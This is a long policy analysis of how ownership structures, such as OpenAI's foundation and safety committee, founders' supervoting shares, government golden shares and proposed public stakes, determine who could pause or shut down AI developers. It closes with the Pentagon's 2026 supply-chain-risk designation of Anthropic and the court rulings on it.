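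The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the foundation had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop a widely used method of training language models on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He may help the committee judge the information it receives, but it still depends on the company for that information.

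### Decisions on safety and security

In May 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the certificate of incorporation changed the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. The operating agreement of OpenAI's previous commercial entity had imposed a primary duty to the mission.

The certificate now changes that duty for safety and security issues. On these, directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule applies to the committee's members.

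Suppose delaying a model's release by three months would cost OpenAI Group $5 billion in revenue but reduce the risk that the model helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the lost revenue against the risk. OpenAI Group's directors must disregard the loss to shareholders, but they could still oppose the delay if they believed that the revenue would pay for safety research or that a less careful rival would take the lead.

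The rule's effect therefore depends on which decisions count as safety and security issues, a phrase that Bracy and Aguilar note the certificate does not define. A proposal to halt a dangerous release clearly qualifies, but an order for more computing chips or a campaign against a safety law may not. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying. If directors treat a decision as purely commercial, they can balance the mission against profit.

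### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a broader promise in its Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's certificate of incorporation. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI made this commitment because it feared that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions.

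The restructuring plan of December 2024 did not mention this promise. The attorneys general preserved it by requiring OpenAI Group to adopt the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this in 2025 but noted that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate. In September 2026 the coalition found the promise still on OpenAI's website, with little public indication of how the company regarded it.

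No share class gives its holder a right to invoke OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that is safe enough and close enough to AGI. OpenAI would have to decide for itself whether a rival qualified. The foundation could appoint directors who believed that a particular rival did. If those directors treated the choice as a safety issue, they could have OpenAI stop competing without considering the cost to shareholders, which would probably be enormous.

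### OpenAI's account and its critics

OpenAI calls its arrangements "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". It has a reasonable case on paper, because the foundation can choose the whole board and a committee outside the company can order a halt to releases. How the foundation uses these rights is harder to judge. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders cannot easily tell how well a company is governed because it has to publish so little.

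In its first assessment, in November 2025, the Not For Private Gain coalition called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It valued the committee's power and the mission-only rule most. It doubted that the foundation would use its power over directors independently, because nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. It also warned that the warrant, which rewards a tenfold rise in the share price, could lead the foundation to favour speed over caution.

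Not For Private Gain's September 2026 assessment was more critical. The coalition judged that OpenAI was complying with the terms on Class N, but rated it "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. The evidence for that rating is indirect. Poor decisions before the attack suggest that OpenAI gave safety too little weight, but do not show that its directors considered shareholders' profits. The coalition gave the same rating to OpenAI's support for the foundation because the committee appeared to lack staff.

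The coalition also complained that Kolter was still the only foundation director who was not also a director of OpenAI Group. Christiano, who is only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, became the second when he was appointed soon afterwards.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this left out the foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about whether the foundation employed safety researchers, so he may have meant only that it did no safety research.

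### Class N and the planned listing

OpenAI submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 8 June 2026. SmartAsset reports that the company had not decided when to list and that Altman had suggested a listing was unlikely before 2027. The draft was confidential, so the public could not learn from it which share classes OpenAI planned to sell or whether Class N would change.

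The existing terms give the foundation some control over that choice. OpenAI Group needs the foundation's written approval to issue stock that can vote in director elections, except for Class B stock issued in acquisitions and similar deals. The exception implies that Class B has some vote on directors, perhaps one that would begin only if Class N ended. If so, OpenAI Group would probably need approval to sell new Class B shares to the public for cash, but this clause would not require approval for new shares without a vote on directors.

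A listing could also make the foundation's directors easier to remove. If the foundation had 22 per cent of the votes and bought none of the new shares, and those shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company, its stake would fall to about 20 per cent. The other shareholders could then remove a director with about 83 per cent of their votes, down from 86 per cent.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that the foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive the listing. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations to which Bracy and Aguilar belong, has asked the SEC to ensure that OpenAI fully discloses its governance risks. Bracy and Aguilar want the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until the company has disclosed them, because buyers may not realise that the foundation can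 put the mission ahead of the share price.

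## Founders' supervoting shares at SpaceX, Meta, Alphabet and Thinking Machines

At several other AI developers, the founders hold the decisive votes, usually through supervoting shares. If one or two founders have more than half of the votes, they can block a dissolution that needs shareholder approval, even if every other owner wants it.

The stake a founder needs for a voting majority depends on the number of votes per share. If the founder's shares have *m* votes each and everyone else's have one, the founder needs just over 1/(*m* + 1) of the shares. With ten votes per share, that is about 9.1 per cent of the company, and with 100 votes, about 1 per cent. Non-voting stock lowers the figure. If half of all shares have no vote, a founder with ten votes per share needs only about 4.5 per cent.

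According to Mondaq, a buyer may refuse to sign a merger agreement until the target company's majority holder promises to vote for it, because the holder could otherwise vote the deal down after the board had approved it.

| Company | Votes per share | Founders' economic stake | Founders' votes | What ends the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (June 2026) | Class A 1, Class B 10 | Elon Musk: about 46%, or 40% without unvested shares | 83.5% | Transfer outside a permitted group |
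| Meta (October 2026) | Class A 1, Class B 10, planned Class C none | Mark Zuckerberg: 13.4% | 60.6% | Most transfers, but not death or departure |
| Alphabet (recent years) | Class A 1, Class B 10, Class C none | Larry Page and Sergey Brin: a little over a tenth together | A little over half together | Most transfers, and death after a grace period |
| Thinking Machines (2025 reports) | Founders' shares 100 | Not public | Not public | Not public |

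Unlike Anthropic's Class F share, ordinary supervoting shares lose influence as new voting stock comes in.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) puts Musk's share of the votes at 83.5 per cent if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, which they did. A table in *S-1/A#2*, an amended version of the company's US filing, puts his share at 84.4 per cent because it also counts 350 million shares that he has options to buy.

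Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has not yet earned. A billion of them vest in stages as SpaceX's market value rises, but only if the company also establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Vesting of the rest depends on market value and data centres in space. Without all these unearned shares, he would still have about 79 per cent of the votes.

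SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas law, like Delaware's, gives shareholders a vote on a voluntary dissolution. Texas requires two-thirds approval unless the charter sets a lower figure. Shareholders other than Musk together hold 16.5 per cent of the votes, too few to approve a dissolution without him. If SpaceX issued every Class A share its present charter authorises, Musk would still hold a majority of about 58 per cent, not counting any preferred stock to which the board gave votes.

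Class B shareholders also elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B share exists, which gives them five seats on a board of eight. Only a majority of Class B can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. A group of investors pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he can therefore be fired only if he votes for his own removal.

Musk's power to choose most of the board could last much longer than his majority of the general vote. Class B shares convert to Class A when their holder sells them to an outsider, so Musk's sales would shrink the class. Other holders have about 384 million Class B shares. If Musk kept slightly more than that and sold all his other shares, he would own about 3 per cent of SpaceX and have about 19 per cent of the general votes, but would still choose most of the board. He could no longer block a dissolution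 on his own in a shareholder vote, but the directors he chose could decline to propose one.

The filing describes no time limit on these rights. Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to family members, certain trusts and some charities, so Musk's heirs could inherit control. It would be harder for Musk to commit his votes in advance, because a binding agreement that gave someone else control over them would count as a transfer and convert the shares, unless an exception applied. For example, if he promised a safety trustee that he would vote for a shutdown under certain conditions, he might lose the extra votes that made the promise valuable.

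Other shareholders have few ways to resist. The charter opts out of the class votes that Texas law would otherwise give Class A. To put forward a proposal on, say, Grok's safety, a shareholder must have held $1 million of stock or 3 per cent of the voting shares for six months. The shareholder must also solicit holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power, which is impossible without soliciting Musk. The Council of Institutional Investors objected to the structure just before the listing, arguing that the unequal votes and the separate right to elect directors reinforce each other (CII 2026).

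### Meta

Zuckerberg has a smaller majority, but he can still defeat any dissolution that Meta's other shareholders support. On 1 October 2026 he held about 341.2 million Class B shares and 1.2 million Class A shares, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). All the other shareholders together had 39.4 per cent of the votes.

Later that month Meta announced a class of non-voting shares, Class C. Each shareholder will receive one Class C share for each share they own, and trading should begin in January 2027. Meta can then sell Class C shares to pay for AI, which it expects to push its capital spending to between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Hoffman (2026) notes in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* that the shares could also pay for acquisitions and for recruiting AI researchers.

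Meta didn't need the new share class to preserve Zuckerberg's voting majority in the near term. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) reports, citing a company filing, that Meta could have raised about $700 billion in equity before he lost it. That would cover about five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. But Zuckerberg told the board committee negotiating the plan that he would not support a significant share issue that reduced his voting control.

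In return, the committee proposed sunsets that would convert his Class B shares to ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. He refused those too, but the committee did obtain limits on his sales. He and related holders can freely sell only 20 per cent of their Class C shares at first, and restrictions on the rest should stop him from cashing out while keeping all his votes. Selling that first 20 per cent would reduce his stake from 13.4 to about 12.1 per cent and leave his voting power unchanged. Without the restrictions, he could sell all his Class C shares and keep 60.6 per cent of the votes with 6.7 per cent of the company.

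Class A holders did not vote on the plan because Zuckerberg could approve it alone, according to Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026). The plan also helps him personally, since he could sell Class C shares to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires. Some shareholders have sued to block it (Dina, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*, 2026). They have reason to think a suit could work, because Facebook, as Meta was then called, proposed a similar class in 2016 and dropped it in 2017, shortly before a shareholder lawsuit was due to go to trial.

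### What the other shareholders wanted

Shareholder proposals give some idea of how Meta's other owners would vote. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta to report on the risk that generative AI would spread false information. The proposal won about 17 per cent of the total vote.

Meta does not publish results by share class, which PRI criticises in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta*, so any figure that excludes Zuckerberg is an estimate. If he cast about 61 per cent of all possible votes against the proposal and every other share voted, support among the others was about 44 per cent. If only three-quarters of the other shares voted, it was about 52 per cent. By these estimates, roughly half of the outside vote favoured the proposal, although the overall result looked like a heavy defeat.

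Proposals on Meta's share structure have won more support. An earlier request for one vote per share won 25.79 per cent of the vote, or more than 60 per cent of the votes outside Zuckerberg's control, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*. In May 2026 shareholders again rejected a proposal on the dual-class structure, and also rejected proposals on oversight of AI data use and data protection in AI chatbots, according to Webull's *Meta Shareholders Reject Proposal On Dual Class Capital Structure* (2026).

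Proposals of this kind only make requests of the board, so even a majority vote would not have compelled Meta to act. A vote for a report on misinformation also does not imply support for a shutdown, since an investor may want better information about a risk because it threatens the profits of a business they think should continue.

### Alphabet and DeepMind

Two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control Alphabet, Google's parent company. Each has about a quarter of the votes, so they can block a dissolution together but not alone. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide. Either founder can leave voting control to the other at death, but the shares then convert to Class A after nine months.

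Google created the model for Meta's plan. It announced a non-voting Class C stock in April 2012, and shareholders sued. Under a settlement approved in 2013, Google agreed to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded at more than 1 per cent below Class A over the first year. It distributed the shares in April 2014 and owed compensation the next year. The discount on Class C shares suggests that investors evidently placed some value on Class A votes, even though Class A holders could not outvote the founders.

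DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI developer, once tried to gain more independence from this control. The London company sold itself to Google in 2014 after its founders secured a promise of an ethics board, whose members Google never publicly named. In May 2021, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy. They had proposed a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use, arguing that no single corporation should control powerful AI. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told staff that spring. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory.

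Google owned DeepMind, so DeepMind's leaders could only ask. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's ordinary shares can replace its directors and rewrite its constitution, unless someone outside the parent holds a protected class of shares with a veto. Before the sale, DeepMind could have issued a golden share to an independent charity, with a veto over changes to DeepMind's ethics board. Google would then have needed the charity's consent to make those changes. After the sale, only Google could authorise such a share, and it had little reason to. A developer that wants this protection therefore has to obtain it before agreeing to a sale, while it can still refuse.

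### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. That year, The Information reported that the founding team's shares have 100 votes each and that the other founders had given Murati the right to vote theirs. She also reportedly has one more board vote than all the other directors combined.

Murati's board votes matter more for a shutdown than her shares do, because shareholders do not vote on pausing a training run or withdrawing a model. If the reports are right, she could order or reverse either step even if every other director objected. She could also prevent the board from proposing a dissolution, so shareholders would never vote on it.

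The company is private and has not published its charter, so outsiders cannot tell whether these rights end if Murati leaves or sells her stake. It is also unclear whether founders who leave can withdraw the proxy over their votes. If they can, Murati's share of the general vote could shrink with each departure, though her votes on the board would not. Another founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in October 2025.

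### Whether founders' control should expire

Founders usually defend supervoting shares as protection from short-term pressure. A commentary in Fortune (2016) described the non-voting class Facebook proposed that year as a pre-emptive defence against activist investors, who buy enough stock to influence the board and then press for quick returns. The argument has some force for AI safety. A founder with a secure majority can withhold a profitable model for a year without fearing that investors will replace the board, but can also release it over their objections.

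In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that founder control may be valuable at first but argue that it should not last forever. They point out that a founder who was the best leader when the company listed may not be twenty years later, as the business changes and the founder ages. Founders also tend to sell shares, so they bear less of the loss from their own mistakes. They propose that the extra votes expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unaffiliated with the founder vote to extend them.

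Bebchuk and Kastiel do not expect founders to give up control voluntarily when it becomes inefficient. Suppose ending Zuckerberg's control would make Meta worth $100 billion more. With 13.4 per cent of the company, he would gain $13.4 billion. If control were worth $20 billion to him, he would refuse, and the other shareholders would forgo $86.6 billion. Musk, with 40 per cent of SpaceX, would gain $40 billion from the same improvement and would accept if he valued control at the same amount. Zuckerberg has rejected every proposed sunset, as Bebchuk and Kastiel would predict, but he may have done so because he sincerely believes Meta needs him.

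*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, tests how the value of founder control changes as a company ages. It matches American dual-class companies with similar single-class companies and compares their market value relative to their assets in the years after listing. The dual-class companies started with a higher valuation on average, but this premium disappeared within six to nine years and then became a discount. Google listed in 2004 and Facebook in 2012, so both are well past that point, while SpaceX listed only recently.

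The comparison supports the claim that founder control loses value, but it does not necessarily show that sunsets would restore that value. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, examined the effect of sunsets more directly by comparing dual-class companies with and without them. Seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent founder control traded at a significant discount to those with sunsets. However, companies choose their own charters, so founders who accept a sunset may differ in other ways from those who refuse.

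Both studies measure value to shareholders, which is a poor guide to whether a company would stop dangerous work. If Zuckerberg's extra votes expired and the board proposed dissolving Meta, its dispersed investors could approve the dissolution over his opposition. They could also replace directors who had paused a profitable model, which they can't do today without his support.

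## Veto shares held by governments

Governments, like founders and trusts, hold special shares, usually because they want to prevent shutdowns. In September 2025, the US government kept part of a steel plant running by threatening a veto.

### The Class G share in US Steel

The Japanese steelmaker Nippon Steel completed its purchase of US Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025. To win President Trump's approval, the two companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a golden share, a single share of Class G preferred stock with no financial stake. Under this share, US Steel needs the government's written consent for certain decisions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced many of them on social media (Fortune, 2025), and the companies named others when they closed the deal.

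| Decision that needs consent at US Steel | Nearest equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Closing or idling an American plant, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages | Closing a data centre or a research unit |
| Moving production or jobs out of the United States | Training or running models abroad |
| Cutting or delaying promised investment | Cancelling planned computing capacity |
| Moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, or reincorporating abroad | Moving the company to another country |
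| Buying a competing American business | Buying a rival laboratory |
| Changing the company's name | The same |

Some decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing also need consent. The government may appoint one independent director too, according to S&P Global.

US Steel's charter gives the veto to Trump by name. While he is president, the company needs "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" (quoted in Spotlight PA, 2025). At any other time, it needs the consent of the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House said the share belonged to whoever was president, which doesn't fit the charter's wording. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* therefore treats the right as personal. The practical difference may be small, since both departments answer to the sitting president.

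In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump wrote that national security depended on the company and its plants continuing to operate. He chose William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the consent rights for him. According to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025), Kimmitt can therefore veto a plant closure.

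### Granite City

The government's veto was tested at Granite City Works in Illinois. US Steel had idled the plant's last working blast furnace in 2023, but the mill kept rolling slabs the company made elsewhere. In early September 2025 the company told the plant's roughly 800 workers that it would stop sending slabs that autumn. It planned to keep paying them, so the plant would have stood idle without layoffs.

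Lutnick called David Burritt, US Steel's chief executive, and told him that Trump would not let the company stop supplying the slabs and would use the golden share if necessary, the Wall Street Journal reported on 19 September. The company reversed its decision the same day and said it would keep supplying them.

Trump later claimed to have vetoed the closure, which Burritt denies in CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*. Lutnick's account is closer to Burritt's. At a June 2026 event marking a year since the deal, he indicated that the government had not had to use the share, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*. The government appears to have threatened a veto but never formally exercised one. The company withdrew its plan before anyone had to refuse consent in writing.

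A count of formal vetoes would therefore miss the clearest effect of this share. Lutnick said "A little bit" when asked whether the share had influenced US Steel's decisions, and described officials talking to managers about ways to grow whenever the managers considered cuts. Burritt, however, told CBS that nothing in the share prevented the company from doing what it wanted, though he accepted that closing a plant would need approval.

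The plant is now busier than it was before the dispute. US Steel began preparing to restart one of the plant's two blast furnaces in December 2025 and has since brought it back into production, citing customer demand, according to SteelOrbis' *US Steel talebi karşılamak için Granite City’deki yüksek fırınını iki yılın ardından*. The company may have misjudged the market, in which case the government was right to resist. Or managers who knew they couldn't close the plant may have looked harder for a use for it.

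Even a firm veto on closures could not have brought in customers. Burritt said that the company "can't guarantee things are going to stay open". A president who can forbid a closure also takes some of the blame for any that goes ahead. Noah (2026) argues in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections* that the share has put Trump in a difficult position.

A share with the same terms could make it harder for an AI developer to halt operations for safety reasons. If the board shut a data centre for a year because it no longer trusted the models running there, that would arguably count as idling a facility, which would require the president's consent. A two-week pause would probably count as an ordinary stoppage. The president could not use the share to order a closure.

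### China's special management shares

The Chinese government has taken very small stakes, called special management shares, in companies that run online media. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1 per cent of a Beijing unit of ByteDance, TikTok's parent. One of the three was a fund backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The stake came with one of the unit's three board seats, which went to a government official, Wu Shugang.

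Press reports have since said that this director has a say in the unit's strategy and mergers, and controls content on its Chinese platforms. ByteDance says the stake relates only to services inside China, where it needed the arrangement to obtain media licences. A 1 per cent holder can't block anything with its votes, and the other two directors can outvote this one. The influence must therefore come from specific rights written into the unit's rules, or from the power of the regulator behind the investor to withdraw a licence.

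A state fund took a similar 1 per cent stake in a media unit of Alibaba in January 2023. ByteDance and Alibaba both develop large AI models, Doubao and Qwen, but the powers reported at ByteDance concern what its platforms publish and don't include a right to forbid or prolong a training run.

The nearest case at a company that mainly develops AI is DeepSeek, which raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026, its first money from outside investors. The commercial investors, including the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, invested through a partnership run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. They got no votes and can't sell for five years. China's state fund for the AI industry invested directly, received votes and faces no such restriction on selling, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*, which adds that Reuters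 could not independently verify this.

ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* puts the fund's contribution at about 1 billion yuan and DeepSeek's value at $52 billion to $59 billion, which makes the fund's stake roughly a quarter of 1 per cent. Liang keeps about 84 per cent of the votes. Chinese company law generally requires two-thirds of the votes to dissolve a company, merge it or change its articles, so he can do any of these over the fund's objection.

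The reported terms include votes but no veto. ciw.news also writes that Beijing got the only outside "seat", which may or may not mean a place on the board. A board seat or an unpublished consent right would matter far more than the fund's votes. Without either, the stake resembles a special management share only in its size. According to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to building artificial general intelligence, so the fund bought into a company that had no plan to stop pursuing it. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion more in October, so the structure may already be out of date.

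### The limits in European law

European Union law limits governments' freedom to hold golden shares, which give them a veto over certain company decisions. The EU treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital between member states, and a government veto can deter investors from other countries because they could not fully control the company they bought. From the early 2000s, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down a series of golden shares on this ground.

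When Britain privatised BAA, the owner of Heathrow and other airports, in 1987, the government kept a special share with a face value of one pound. The share meant that BAA needed the transport secretary's consent to wind itself up or to sell certain airports. BAA's articles also prevented any investor from holding more than 15 per cent of the voting shares.

Britain argued that these were ordinary company rules, which applied to British and foreign investors alike. The court rejected this in *Commission v United Kingdom* (2003). The government had used its public powers to put the rules in the articles, so they did not come from the normal operation of company law. They could also deter foreign investors even though they treated all investors the same. Britain had not tried to justify the restrictions on public-interest grounds, so it lost.

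At Volkswagen, the special rights came from a 1960 German law that capped every shareholder at 20 per cent of the votes and required more than 80 per cent approval for decisions that normally needed 75 per cent. The state of Lower Saxony owned about a fifth of the company, which was too little for a veto under the normal rule but enough under the higher threshold. The cap stopped any other shareholder from outvoting it. The law also let Lower Saxony and the federal government each appoint two members to the supervisory board, which oversees the managers.

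In 2007 the court ruled against Germany. The cap and the high threshold together let public authorities block major decisions with a smaller investment than company law ordinarily requires, and the appointment right gave them more influence than their shares justified. Germany repealed the cap and the appointment right but kept the 80 per cent threshold. The European Commission sued again and lost in 2013, because the court had ruled against the threshold only in combination with the cap, so Lower Saxony still has its veto.

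Another clause of the Volkswagen law, which neither case concerned, requires two-thirds of the supervisory board to approve building or relocating a plant. Employees' representatives hold half of the seats, so they can block a relocation if they vote together.

The court also upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies in 2002. The shares let the government oppose a sale of pipelines and similar assets. The court accepted them because they protected the energy supply and left officials little discretion. The minister had to act within a short fixed period and give reasons tied to energy policy, and the companies could challenge the decision in court.

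By that standard, a French golden share in Mistral, an AI developer based in Paris, might survive a legal challenge if it gave a minister three weeks to block the transfer of model weights to a hostile buyer on stated security grounds. A right to refuse any sale or closure at the minister's discretion would probably be struck down. The US Steel share is closer to this discretionary right, but no comparable treaty rule applies to it. Britain has left the EU, so the BAA judgment would no longer prevent the British government from taking a golden share in a developer based in London.

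### Proposals for public stakes in American developers

Klaassen (2026) reports in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* that the US government owned stakes in 40 companies by November 2026. The first was a 9.9 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, acquired in August 2025 and largely paid for with grants that Intel was already due to receive. Klaassen describes the purchases as bids for control without an exit strategy, but the Intel terms were milder. The government became the largest shareholder without gaining a veto, since it took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

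Several people have also proposed public stakes in AI developers. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, compares mechanisms by whether they redistribute the gains from AI and whether they strengthen public oversight. A non-voting share can redistribute gains but does not affect oversight, while a golden share can strengthen oversight but does not redistribute gains.

| Proposal | Votes, seats or vetoes | Money |
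|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported idea | None reported | 5% of the equity |
| Sanders's bill | Voting shares and as many directors as the other owners | 50% of the equity, with annual payments to every American |
| Trump administration's talks | Undecided | A stake for children's savings accounts or for a sovereign wealth fund |
| Kalash's public fund | Few or none | Small stakes, or rights to buy shares later |

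OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its equity so that citizens can share in the profits (Kalash 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). At the company's March 2026 valuation, the stake would be worth about $43 billion. Sam Altman has suggested that other developers should do the same. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* offers other possible motives, such as winning Trump's favour or government contracts. If the shares carried the right to vote for directors, OpenAI Group would probably need its foundation's written approval to issue them, and 5 per cent would still fall far short of a blocking minority.

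Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The government would hold voting shares and have equal representation on each company's board, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*.

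With half the votes, the government could block a dissolution, and its directors could refuse to propose one. But its directors would make up only half the board, so they could not order a pause in training unless at least one other director joined them.

Half of Anthropic's Class A shares would give the government only about 25 per cent of the general votes, because the founders have a fixed 50.1 per cent. The trust's right to elect most of the directors also rules out equal representation for the government. The bill would have to override both arrangements to provide the control that Sanders wants.

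The Trump administration has considered public stakes but has not settled on terms. In June 2026 Trump said his team would "look into" the idea, which he called a partnership with the public. According to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured using the shares to fund Trump Accounts, which are savings accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund. Both proposals concerned how to distribute money. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the plan, and one AI lobbyist doubted that any company would seriously try to carry it out.

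Supporters of public ownership have a reasonable argument about power. Sanders argues that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge and should benefit everyone, and he wants the public to control the companies democratically. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) make a broader case for public equity and argue that its critics overlook the "civic dividends". A government that owns half of a developer can at least ask questions in the boardroom, whereas a regulator might have to go to court to get the same questions answered.

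Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees with Sanders that the concentration of power and wealth is the most urgent risk from AI, but reaches a very different conclusion about how to address it. American Action Forum, a think tank, expects that government directors would use their seats for unrelated political aims and that the companies would use the connection to obtain rules that kept out competitors. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, predicts that foreign customers would stop trusting American AI companies, much as Americans distrust the Chinese company Huawei.

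A public stake also gives the government a financial reason to keep a developer running, though its officials might have to decide whether to order a long safety pause. If such a pause cut the value of an $850 billion company by a tenth, a government with a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4 billion, and one with 50 per cent would lose more than $42 billion.

Kalash would deal with this conflict by placing small stakes in a separate fund with limited voting rights and keeping the fund out of decisions about regulation. The Hoover Institution describes one precedent, a Canadian public fund whose board, not elected politicians, appoints the managers and sets investment policy. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, is another precedent with a strong reputation, though the country's parliament still argues about how the fund should use its rights as an owner.

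Protecting a public fund from political direction has a drawback for anyone who hopes that public ownership will make AI safer. The fund's managers have to think about returns, so they are unlikely to use its votes to stop a dangerous model. If politicians can direct the fund, they can demand a halt, but they can also demand that a reluctant developer keep going.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government put pressure on Anthropic in 2026 without owning a share in the company. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department demanded the right to "all lawful use" of Anthropic's Claude models, but the company refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

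On 27 February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply-chain risk. His department then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in their work for it. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the products permanently and banned defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

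Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August, the California court set aside the designation made under one of them. That statute covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the court held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit the definition. The court also called the government's record "slim".

The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The second statute refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, whatever the company's motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court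 Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. They also found that the department had acted because of a contract dispute, not to punish Anthropic for its public statements on AI safety.

The evidence of risk included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, as the words around it do, and warned that the government could now exclude any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

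The ruling hurts Anthropic less than the original announcement threatened to. It covers work for the Defense Department and does not bar the company from working with other federal agencies. The court noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Earlier in the case, when it refused to suspend the ban, the court called the financial harm to one company "relatively contained", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A developer that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse the department.

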